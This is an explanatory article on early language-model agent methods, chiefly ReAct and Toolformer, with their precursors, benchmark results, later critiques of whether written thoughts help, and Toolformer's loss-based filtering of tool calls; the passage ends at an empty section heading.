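# ReAct and Toolformer: how early language model agents learned to reason, act and call tools

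## Why language models needed tools

ReAct and Toolformer are two early methods for connecting a language model to outside programs such as search engines and calculators. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternates with actions such as searches, and the model continued the pattern. In *Toolformer*, published four months later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to insert requests to tools into its own text. Lambert calls ReAct's alternation "the pattern every modern agent still uses" in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture that follows tool use up to 2026. An agent here is a model that chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task ends.

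The models in both papers are long obsolete, and the scores below are outdated, but current systems still come with tools because of the problems these papers addressed.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

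p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a single token, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training uses enormous amounts of text. For example, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained LaMDA, Google's conversation model, on 1.56 trillion words.

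After this training, the easiest way to get a particular behaviour is through the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. A prompt can include exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and researchers call a model used this way "frozen". Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Reinforcement learning also changes them. The model produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

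### Where prediction alone fails

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. In an example from Thoppilan and colleagues, a user brought up the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's first draft of a reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró. The claim reads well but is implausible, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s.

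A language model can also give an answer that was once true but is now out of date, because its parameters stop changing when training ends. In another LaMDA example, the draft answer to "How old is Rafael Nadal?" is 31, but the search tool returns 35.

Language models get arithmetic wrong for a related reason. In an example from Schick and colleagues, 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test, and the model has to fill in the percentage. The answer is 29%, since 400 / 1,400 = 0.2857. But the sentence would read just as well with 25% or 35%, and a model that has learned mostly from how sentences read has little basis for choosing the right number. A calculator returns 0.29, which the model only has to rewrite as "29%". Schick and colleagues tested the original GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, without tools on three collections of short arithmetic word problems, and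 it got between 10% and 20% right.

The models did even worse on dates. On questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, GPT-3 scored 0.8% and GPT-J, an open model about 25 times smaller, scored 3.9%. These tests were somewhat harsh, because the prompts gave instructions but no examples, and that version of GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. Some of the failures probably came from misreading the task rather than from bad arithmetic. But even a model that understood the date question would have had to guess, because today's date was in neither its parameters nor the prompt.

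Schick and colleagues thought that a bigger model could solve only part of these problems. The LaMDA results fit that view. Larger versions made more claims that a source could support, perhaps because they had memorised more, but a memorised age for Nadal is wrong after his next birthday. Lambert gives a different kind of example, a request to move all the research papers in a downloads folder and rename them by date. A model that can only write text may describe how to do this, but it cannot move or rename the files.

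### Reasoning on paper

One remedy for bad arithmetic was to have the model write out its working, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) called a chain of thought. In the paper's best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary example would give the question and then the answer, 11. The paper's version first shows that two cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new question, about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example. When the example included the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

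Prompted with eight handwritten examples of this sort, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a standard collection of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. The gain appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and did worse than when they answered directly.

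Wei and colleagues also tested more mundane explanations for the effect. The model might benefit merely from producing more tokens before it answers, so they had it print a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. This did about as well as no working at all, and so did working written after the answer. The written steps therefore seem to matter, and they have to come before the answer.

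Chain-of-thought prompting could not give a model new information. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, they found that 46% of the chains were nearly right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. A calculator would have corrected some of those. Factual questions are harder for the method, because a false statement early in the chain becomes a premise for everything after it. Yao and colleagues later inspected 50 wrong chain-of-thought answers to questions that require combining Wikipedia passages, and attributed 56% of them to invented facts or reasoning. They found the same problem in 14% of the correct answers they checked.

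### Systems that acted

Meanwhile, other groups were connecting models to browsers and robots. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer long-form questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page, and had to output one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

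Next-token training alone does not teach a model the format of these commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person judged which of two answers was better, and used them to train a reward model to predict such judgements. They tried reinforcement learning against the reward model, but their best system used a simpler method, generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Imitation alone would probably not have got past 50%, so the comparisons seem to have been worth the money, but the whole process took a lot of human work for one tool.

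WebGPT also had no place to write out its reasoning. Any text other than a valid command counted as an invalid action and used up a step. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. It could not record a remark such as "this page is no use, try the author's name instead" or refer to it later.

LaMDA, from January 2022, needed people in similar numbers. It could use a search system, a calculator and a translator through one text interface. After the model drafted a reply, a further stage of the same model sent queries to the tools and used the results to write either another query or a reply to the user. In the Gascoigne conversation, this stage replaced the claim about Miró with a statement that the sculptor had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and included a link. To teach the model this, Thoppilan and colleagues collected 4,000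 dialogues with 40,000 turns, in which crowdworkers wrote the search queries and corrected the model's replies. They collected another 1,000 dialogues with 9,000 turns, labelled for whether queries and corrections were right. After training, a known source supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, but crowdworkers with the same tools did far better.

Robotics researchers at Google took a different route, with much less training of the language model and correspondingly less freedom for it. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, in which the model never writes a plan freely. It scores a fixed list of skills that the robot already has, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". A separate learned function estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot stands, and the system multiplies the two:

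score(skill) = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. Using only the language model's score, it chose a correct sequence 67% of the time.

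SayCan had no good way to detect that a skill had failed. In one variant, the model wrote a line of reasoning before the robot moved, for example that the user wanted a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine and that lime soda would be suitable. The model could not revise this reasoning in response to what happened afterwards.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, closed that gap by feeding reports back into the prompt of a frozen model: whether the last skill had worked, which objects were in the scene, what a person had answered to a question. In kitchen trials, some of them with a person deliberately making the robot's skills fail, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks, and the version with reports on both success and objects completed 60.4%. (People supplied the object reports in that experiment, so this is partly a measure of what perfect eyesight would be worth.)

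The name Inner Monologue overstates what the system does, since most of the "monologue" is text that other components inject. In a simulated block-moving task, the model did write short "Robot thought" lines, but these mainly stated the goal. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that Inner Monologue was the first such closed loop and that their own work builds on it, but they deny that it contains real inner thoughts. In *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog, Yao and Cao (2022) make the general criticism that the acting systems did not reason about high-level goals or keep a working memory over a long task. This describes WebGPT and SayCan fairly but is slightly ungenerous to Inner Monologue.

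### TALM and the cost of demonstrations

Letting the model produce its own examples reduces the expense of having people write them. *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) took this approach at Google in May 2022, nine months before Toolformer. The model writes a tool request as plain text, followed by a marker. The software detects the marker, runs the tool and appends the result, and the model then continues to its answer.

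Parisi and colleagues grew the training data in rounds. They first fine-tuned the model on a small set of demonstrations, 150 for factual questions and about 2,000 for math problems. The model then attempted a much larger set of tasks, up to 600 times each. Whenever an attempt reached the known correct answer, they added the whole sequence, including the tool request, to the training set for the next round.

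On the factual questions, the researchers' smallest model, with 220 million parameters, beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had no tools. The search was easy because its index held only passages that the dataset's makers had marked as containing answers. The model also handled some questions outside its training data. When asked how long a car takes to cover 2,450 miles at 535 miles per hour, it gave 4.58 hours, while the model without tools gave 8.5. After the researchers switched to a public search engine, the model could explain what Wordle was, while the one without tools called it "a word generator".

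This method is close to Toolformer's, and Schick and colleagues name TALM as perhaps the closest earlier work. The remaining obstacle was TALM's filter, which can tell good tool requests from bad ones only when someone has supplied the right answer. This limits TALM to particular tasks. Toolformer's filter needs no supplied answers because it keeps a request if the result lowers the model's loss on the words that follow in ordinary text.

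### Put it in the prompt, or train it in

Yao and colleagues chose the prompt. They kept PaLM frozen and gave it between one and six exemplars per task, each a record of a person's thoughts, actions and results. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan were at Princeton, and Jeffrey Zhao, Dian Yu, Nan Du, Izhak Shafran and Yuan Cao at Google's Brain team, where Yao was an intern. The paper came out in October 2022 and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023. The interest went back further. Yao (2024), in *Language Agents*, a doctoral dissertation, recalls suggesting to Narasimhan, after arriving at Princeton in 2019, that GPT-2 "should just solve text games". (One of those games, Zork I, was still unsolved when the dissertation came out.)

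Prompting is attractive because a new task takes only an afternoon of writing examples, with no training run. But the examples take up room in every prompt, and Yao and colleagues concede that complicated tasks may need more of them than fit.

Schick and colleagues chose to train a model to use tools because they wanted it to pick a tool by itself, in any text, without a user setting up the task beforehand. They avoided relying on human annotation partly because of its cost and partly because what people find useful may differ from what helps a model predict. The researchers wrote only a handful of demonstrations for each tool, so Lambert's lecture is nearly right in describing the method as needing none from humans. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a round of fine-tuning. Timo Schick and seven co-authors, among them Jane Dwivedi-Yu and Luke Zettlemoyer, released the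 Toolformer paper from Meta AI in February 2023. Another of the eight, Roberto Dessì, was also at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Eric Hambro joined as a ninth author for the version at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) later that year.

Prompting and training are compatible, and Yao and colleagues also ran a small fine-tuning experiment. Separately, the papers differ in how their models use tools. ReAct's model writes out its reason for searching and its interpretation of the result, and can then search again. Toolformer's model inserts a request, receives the result and continues the sentence.

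## Running a ReAct loop and testing whether its thoughts help

An ordinary agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, A, such as the commands of a search tool. At each step t it receives an observation oₜ, the text that the tool or environment returns. It then picks an action aₜ on the basis of its context, which holds everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions to

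Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, so the model can write any sentence in place of a command. Such a sentence is a thought. It changes nothing outside the model and brings no observation. Its one effect is to lengthen the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thoughtₜ), which alters the probabilities of whatever the model writes next.

Because L is unlimited, an agent would hardly ever find a useful thought by trial and error. A language model has already learned which sentences are likely in a given context, so a few exemplars can prompt it to write useful thoughts.

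### A search through Wikipedia

For factual questions the model had three commands. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if there is no such page. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the task. Much better search tools existed in 2022, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to work out in writing what to look for.

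One hand-written example in the prompt starts with a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The second thought is that the passage returned by the search doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next action is `lookup[eastern sector]`, which returns a sentence naming the High Plains. The third thought is to search for the High Plains, but `search[High Plains]` returns only a notice that the name refers to two different regions. The fourth thought is to use the one in the United States, and a search for that page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The fifth thought is that this is the answer, and `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` ends the run.

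Given a new question, the model writes the thoughts and actions itself. The scaffold, which is the program around the model, stops it after each action, runs the command, adds the result to the text as an observation and lets the model continue. Without this stop, the model would probably invent an observation that reads convincingly like Wikipedia.

### When to think and when to stop

The prompts came in two styles. One, used for HotpotQA and FEVER, had a thought before every action. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER is a set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Yao and colleagues wrote six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and found that adding more did not help.

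The other two tests can take dozens of actions, so there the exemplars contain only occasional thoughts and the model decides when to write one. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with six types of task, such as heating an apple and putting it somewhere. A game can have more than 50 locations. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and instructions such as finding a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. (In the ALFWorld prompts, a thought is a command that begins with "think", and the reply is "OK", so strictly speaking it does bring an observation, though an empty one.)

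The model could take at most seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. Among runs with correct answers, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used every step, so a higher limit would have helped little.

Yao and colleagues tried a fallback for runs that hit the limit without an answer. They had the model write 21 separate chains of thought, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common answer. They also tried the reverse order, starting with this vote and switching to ReAct when the winning answer had fewer than half of the votes, a sign that the answer was unreliable.

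### The results with PaLM

These are the percentages of correct answers from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. HotpotQA counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
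| Vote, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did slightly worse than answering directly without search. It did better on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ by one detail that the model has to look up. The combinations scored highest on both tests, and they matched the vote over 21 sampled chains with only three to five. All these scores were far below those of systems trained specifically for these datasets, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

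Thoughts seemed to matter much more in the long tasks. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues made six prompts per task type from different pairs of exemplars and tested each on 134 new games. The best ReAct prompt won 71% of games, the average one 57% and the worst 48%. The best prompt without thoughts won 45%. When thoughts were limited to the goal and current subgoal, in the style of Inner Monologue, the best prompt won 53%. On 500 WebShop instructions, with a single exemplar, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

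Smaller models could not learn the method from a prompt. On HotpotQA, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct than with any of the three simpler prompts: direct answering, chain of thought and acting alone. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct runs in which the largest model had reached the right answer, and ReAct went from the worst of the four methods to the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well, probably because it teaches a model particular facts, whereas fine-tuning on ReAct runs teaches it how to look facts up.

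### How the runs failed

To see why ReAct trailed chain of thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Reasoning errors, including a characteristic loop in which the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, which the model had trouble recovering from. In the remaining 29%, the answer was right but worded differently from the reference. None of ReAct's failures came from invented facts, the main cause of failure for chain of thought.

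Hallucination accounted for 56% of chain of thought's wrong answers on HotpotQA and none of ReAct's. Among right answers, 14% of chain of thought's and 6% of ReAct's involved some invention along the way. Weighting these figures by each method's accuracy gives a rough overall hallucination rate of 44% for chain of thought and 2% for ReAct. People often misreport this result. A summary on the website Paper Notes, for example, says ReAct cut the rate "from 56% to 6%", which compares chain of thought's wrong answers with ReAct's right ones and understates ReAct's advantage. But the figures come from 50 runs per group, and each failed run got only one label, so a run that looped and also invented something could count as a reasoning error.

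ReAct does sometimes invent things in other settings. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an ALFWorld game, the model had to fetch a keychain and failed after a thought containing a false statement. After a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the model finished the task. Editing two thoughts is much less work than typing dozens of actions. The example also suggests that the thoughts steer the actions, but it is a single game, and the hints gave the model extra help.

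### Placebo thoughts

Comparing ReAct with acting alone shows what happens when the thoughts disappear, but it cannot separate their content from their mere presence. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, kept the thoughts in the ALFWorld exemplars and altered them. In one version they merged all the thoughts into a single plan at the start. In another they replaced them with a placebo, a line telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. Finally, they left the thoughts alone and took both exemplars from a different type of task. These are the percentages of games won:

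| Model (games) | Acting alone | ReAct | Merged at start | Placebo | Reversed | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (134) | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct (134) | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0314 (60) | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0613 (60) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (60) | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

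Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success. They argue that the models imitate exemplars that closely resemble the task, and they call this approximate retrieval rather than reasoning.

The most striking result came from GPT-4-0613, which won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The first version of the study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), does not include this result because it had no acting-alone comparison. The merged plans also did better than interleaved thoughts in four of the five models, so writing a thought between actions was not essential in these games.

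The placebo results differ by model. Only GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus did better with ReAct than by acting alone, and the placebo eliminated the gain in both, with Opus falling from 56.6% to 30%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two GPT-4 versions, which did badly with ReAct, did better with the placebo than with real thoughts. This suggests that the content of thoughts can matter, and that thoughts help some models and hinder others.

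The samples are small, though. Opus's gain of eight games out of 60 with ReAct could be luck, but its drop of 16 games under the placebo is harder to attribute to chance. The 95% intervals in the paper's appendix extend about ten points either side of a 50% score, which is right for 100 games, but for 60 games they should extend nearly 13.

Output format also affected the scores. GPT-4o won no games under any prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands, and the game could not read the commands. Bhambri and colleagues decided against a more tolerant parser so that they would treat all models alike. That is defensible, but a low score may reflect badly formatted output. In *ReflAct*, by Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o with ReAct won 85.1% of 134 ALFWorld games.

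In the WebShop half of the study, every model scored between 1% and 8% with every prompt, which is too low to show a difference between prompts. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the exemplar no longer resembled the task because they chose instructions at random. This is hard to accept, because ReAct's original 40% also came from one exemplar and 500 varied instructions.

Yao and colleagues had their own evidence that ReAct could work with models other than PaLM. With the same ALFWorld prompts, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions won 78.4% of games. But they did not report how that model scored when it acted without thoughts, so the result does not show whether the thoughts helped.

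The most solid part of the critique is the result for exemplars from another task, where every model fell below 7% although the tasks share most of their actions. When the exemplar showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two, GPT-3.5 Instruct dropped from 52% to 9%. But this weakness is not specific to ReAct. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had the merged plan instead of interleaved thoughts, switching both exemplars still cut its score from 46.6% to 10.4%. Exemplars also teach the exact commands that the game accepts, and a model that has never seen the command for heating something may fail for that reason alone.

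### A second look with newer models

Kim and colleagues found that thoughts consistently helped four models, none of them specially trained to reason. GPT-4o went from 76.1% without thoughts to 85.1% with ReAct, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 53.7% to 81.3%. Their results agree with those of Bhambri and colleagues on the position of thoughts, since a single plan at the start did as well as ReAct or slightly better in all four models on ALFWorld. The two groups disagree about content. When Kim and colleagues' prompt asked for a thought about the current state in relation to the goal, instead of one about the next action, GPT-4o rose to 93.3% and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29.1% to 60.5%. Thoughts were as frequent as before, so the improvement must come from their content.

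The same study shows how thoughts do harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, a thought concentrated the probability on fewer next actions. The average entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell from 1.23 to 0.30. A thought therefore makes the action it supports more likely, even when the thought is false and the action is wrong. In one game, the model was looking for a bar of soap and kept returning to a cabinet it had already searched, because its thoughts did not keep track of where it had been. Even GPT-4o failed some games with ReAct that it won without thoughts.

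### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought without exemplars. The critique applies only partly to these models. Explicit ReAct thoughts are now often unnecessary, as the critics would expect. But the models depend less on exemplars, and in most tests their own reasoning does influence what they do.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran ReAct with and without its thoughts on 55 tasks from each of three tests. On ALFWorld, two ordinary models lost 7 and 11 points without thoughts. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 lost 4 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 5, differences of two and three games. Claude 3.7 also scored 13 points higher without thoughts on both WebShop and HotpotQA. A reasoning model still reasons when the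 prompt doesn't ask for thoughts, so these models' results mainly show that asking for a second set is redundant.

Removing the exemplars also hurt Claude 3.7 less than GPT-4o. On ALFWorld, Claude 3.7 fell from 89% to 71% without them, while GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5%. Zhou and colleagues also saw reasoning models plan several steps ahead and make up the observations instead of getting them from the environment. ReAct's halt after each action should prevent this.

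Later work supports the view that requiring thoughts has both benefits and drawbacks. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a forced "think" step before every action brought no consistent gain to customer-service agents, including ones built on GPT-5. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus in simulated physical environments. Both planned better after thinking first but became worse at precise actions such as alignment. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing an agent's scratchpad lowered its score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut its cost by 32%. Most of the agent's advantage over a single call to the model came from other parts of the system.

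Keeping earlier thoughts in the context is the part of ReAct that has held up best. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), written by the models' developers, reports consistently better results when reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the message history, especially in long searches and software engineering. *DeepTool* (2026) reports the same on all seven of its benchmarks. A model that loses its reasoning after every tool call has to reconstruct its plan from the tool outputs.

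Several groups have also applied the idea behind the placebo test by tampering with a model's own reasoning. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model with extra training on ALFWorld chose the better of two actions 86.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 80.75% when it did not. Replacing its reasoning with a plausible but wrong argument cut its accuracy to 50.75%. The same argument cut the accuracy of the model without the extra training to 2.25%, so training had made the model better at resisting bad reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) transplanted reasoning from one decision into another and found a substantial effect on the chosen action, though the effect was weaker when the model already strongly preferred one action.

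Better-controlled experiments tend to find smaller effects. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that must decide whether to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but a comparison with neutral filler showed that much of this change came from disrupting the usual format. The content of the reasoning had a modest influence.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a result close to the original placebo result for a robot controller, even though the controller had been trained with reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its reasoning. It succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own reasoning and in 87% to 91% when that reasoning was replaced with other text. The 91% came from reasoning that recommended the opposite actions. Removing the text changed 18.6% of the actions, so the controller did not ignore it entirely, but the changes made no detectable difference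 to whether the robot succeeded.

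## Building Toolformer's training data and checking the result

Schick and colleagues made Toolformer by fine-tuning GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, on web text to which GPT-J itself had added tool calls. The text was part of CCNet, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. There were five tools:

- a question-answering system called Atlas, itself a language model that looks up passages before answering
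- a search engine that returns short extracts from Wikipedia
- a calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and rounds to two decimal places
- a calendar that returns the current date
- a translation system that puts phrases from 200 languages into English

### From plain text to candidate calls

The researchers wrote one prompt per tool, each with a short instruction and two to five demonstrations, for a total of 18 demonstrations. One demonstration inserts `[QA("Where was Joe Biden born?")]` before "Scranton" in the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania".

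Each prompt ends with a new text from CCNet. Toolformer computes the probability that the model would start a call at each position in that text. It keeps up to five positions where this probability is at least 5%, and has the model write up to five calls at each. Because useful calls to the calculator and the translator are rare, Toolformer allows those two tools up to 20 positions and ten calls at each, with no minimum probability.

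Next, the software ran every call and recorded the result. The calendar tool needed a date for each document, which the researchers took from its web address. Only about 18% of documents had a date in their address.

When the model writes these calls, its prompt contains the whole text, including the words that a call is supposed to help with. The model can more easily produce the calculation 400 divided by 1,400 when "29%" is already in the text. It won't have these later words when it writes a text of its own, so the researchers removed translation calls if the phrase to be translated appeared only after the call.

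### The loss filter

The filter compares how well the model predicts the rest of the text with and without the result. For a call at position i, the weighted loss is

L(z) = −Σⱼ₌ᵢ wⱼ₋ᵢ · ln p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the x's are the tokens of the text and z is whatever the software puts in front of it. The weights are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the five tokens after the call, and zero from then on, so a result has to help almost immediately. Two losses matter:

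L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = the lower of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)

The software keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose.

The comparison includes the call without its result because the question alone can reveal part of the answer. For example, "In which state is Scranton?" makes the name of a state more likely, whatever the tool returns. Toolformer puts the call before the whole text because GPT-J has not yet been trained on calls in the middle of sentences, and the interruption would make its predictions worse.

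Here is an invented example, in which the call changes the probability of the next token only:

| In front of the text | Probability of the next token | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Call without result | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Call with result | 0.90 | 0.04 |

L⁻ is 0.94 and L⁺ is 0.04, a gain of about 0.90, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails a threshold of 1.0. No result could have passed at 1.0, because even a probability of 1 would raise the gain only to 0.94. To pass at 0.5, a result that changes the probability of only one token must make that token about 4.5 times as likely. The factor rises to about 20 at 1.0 and 400 at 2.0. A result that helps with several tokens passes more easily.

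Stricter thresholds therefore leave far fewer training examples. More than a million documents yielded 3,680 calculator examples at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0. Schick and colleagues used 1.0 for most tools but 0.5 for the calculator and the translator.

Toolformer's sample of scored calls suggests that the filter works reasonably well. A search about a war memorial called the Flodden Window scored 5.49, and a correct division of two temperatures scored 1.59. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the model pointlessly divided 85 by 23, and the call scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant passage about a pop single. A sensible calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33. The filter also favors results that agree with the text, even when the text is wrong. If a web page contains a wrong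 figure, the correct result will usually make that figure less likely, and the software will discard the call.

### Training and use

The software merges the surviving calls and their results into the original texts, and GPT-J trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. Each tool contributed at most 25,000 texts, and calculator examples made up only about one in 20 of the total. The training run was small, with up to 2,000 steps of 128 texts each on eight graphics processors.

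Generation stops when the finished model writes the arrow in `[Calculator(400 / 1400) →`. The scaffold runs the calculation and inserts 0.29 and a closing bracket, and the model continues with "29%".

### Results with the tools on and off

Schick and colleagues ran two controls. One was GPT-J fine-tuned on the web text without any calls, and the other was Toolformer with calls switched off. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompts:

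| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J, plain-text training | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| T-REx (statements with a missing fact) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Date questions | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

The tools-off column shows that most of the improvement comes from using the tools. On ASDiv, the training also made the model better at arithmetic without a calculator, probably because it had seen many calculations with correct results, but switching the calculator on raised the score by another 25.6 points.

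On T-REx, Toolformer passed the question to Atlas in 98.1% of cases, so its score largely measures how good Atlas is. Describing the result as a 6.7-billion-parameter model beating GPT-3 is therefore a little misleading. For Natural Questions, the researchers switched Atlas off because it had been trained on that dataset. Toolformer then had to rely on Wikipedia search, and GPT-3 scored higher without using any tools.

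Translation helped much less. The researchers gave the model an English paragraph and a question in one of six other languages. Enabling the tools added 0.2 to 1.8 points, but Toolformer still did worse than the original GPT-J in German, Chinese and Arabic. This was partly because fine-tuning on mostly English web text had weakened the model's ability in other languages. In Arabic, plain-text training alone cut the score from 8.2% to 4.6%. But this cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-J scored 27.0% on the German set when the questions were in English, so good translations should have brought Toolformer close to that score. Toolformer called the translator for most of the German questions and scored 13.5%.

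Learning to call tools did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With calls switched off, Toolformer's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, was 10.3 on Wikipedia articles and 10.5 on web text, the same as after plain-text training. The original GPT-J had 9.9 and 10.6. Calls were switched off because the calculation would otherwise have to cover every call the model might make.

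Schick and colleagues also repeated the procedure with three of the tools on four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Tools began to help only at about 775 million parameters, except for Wikipedia search, which helped some smaller models too, perhaps because it is easy to use.

### How much the model taught itself

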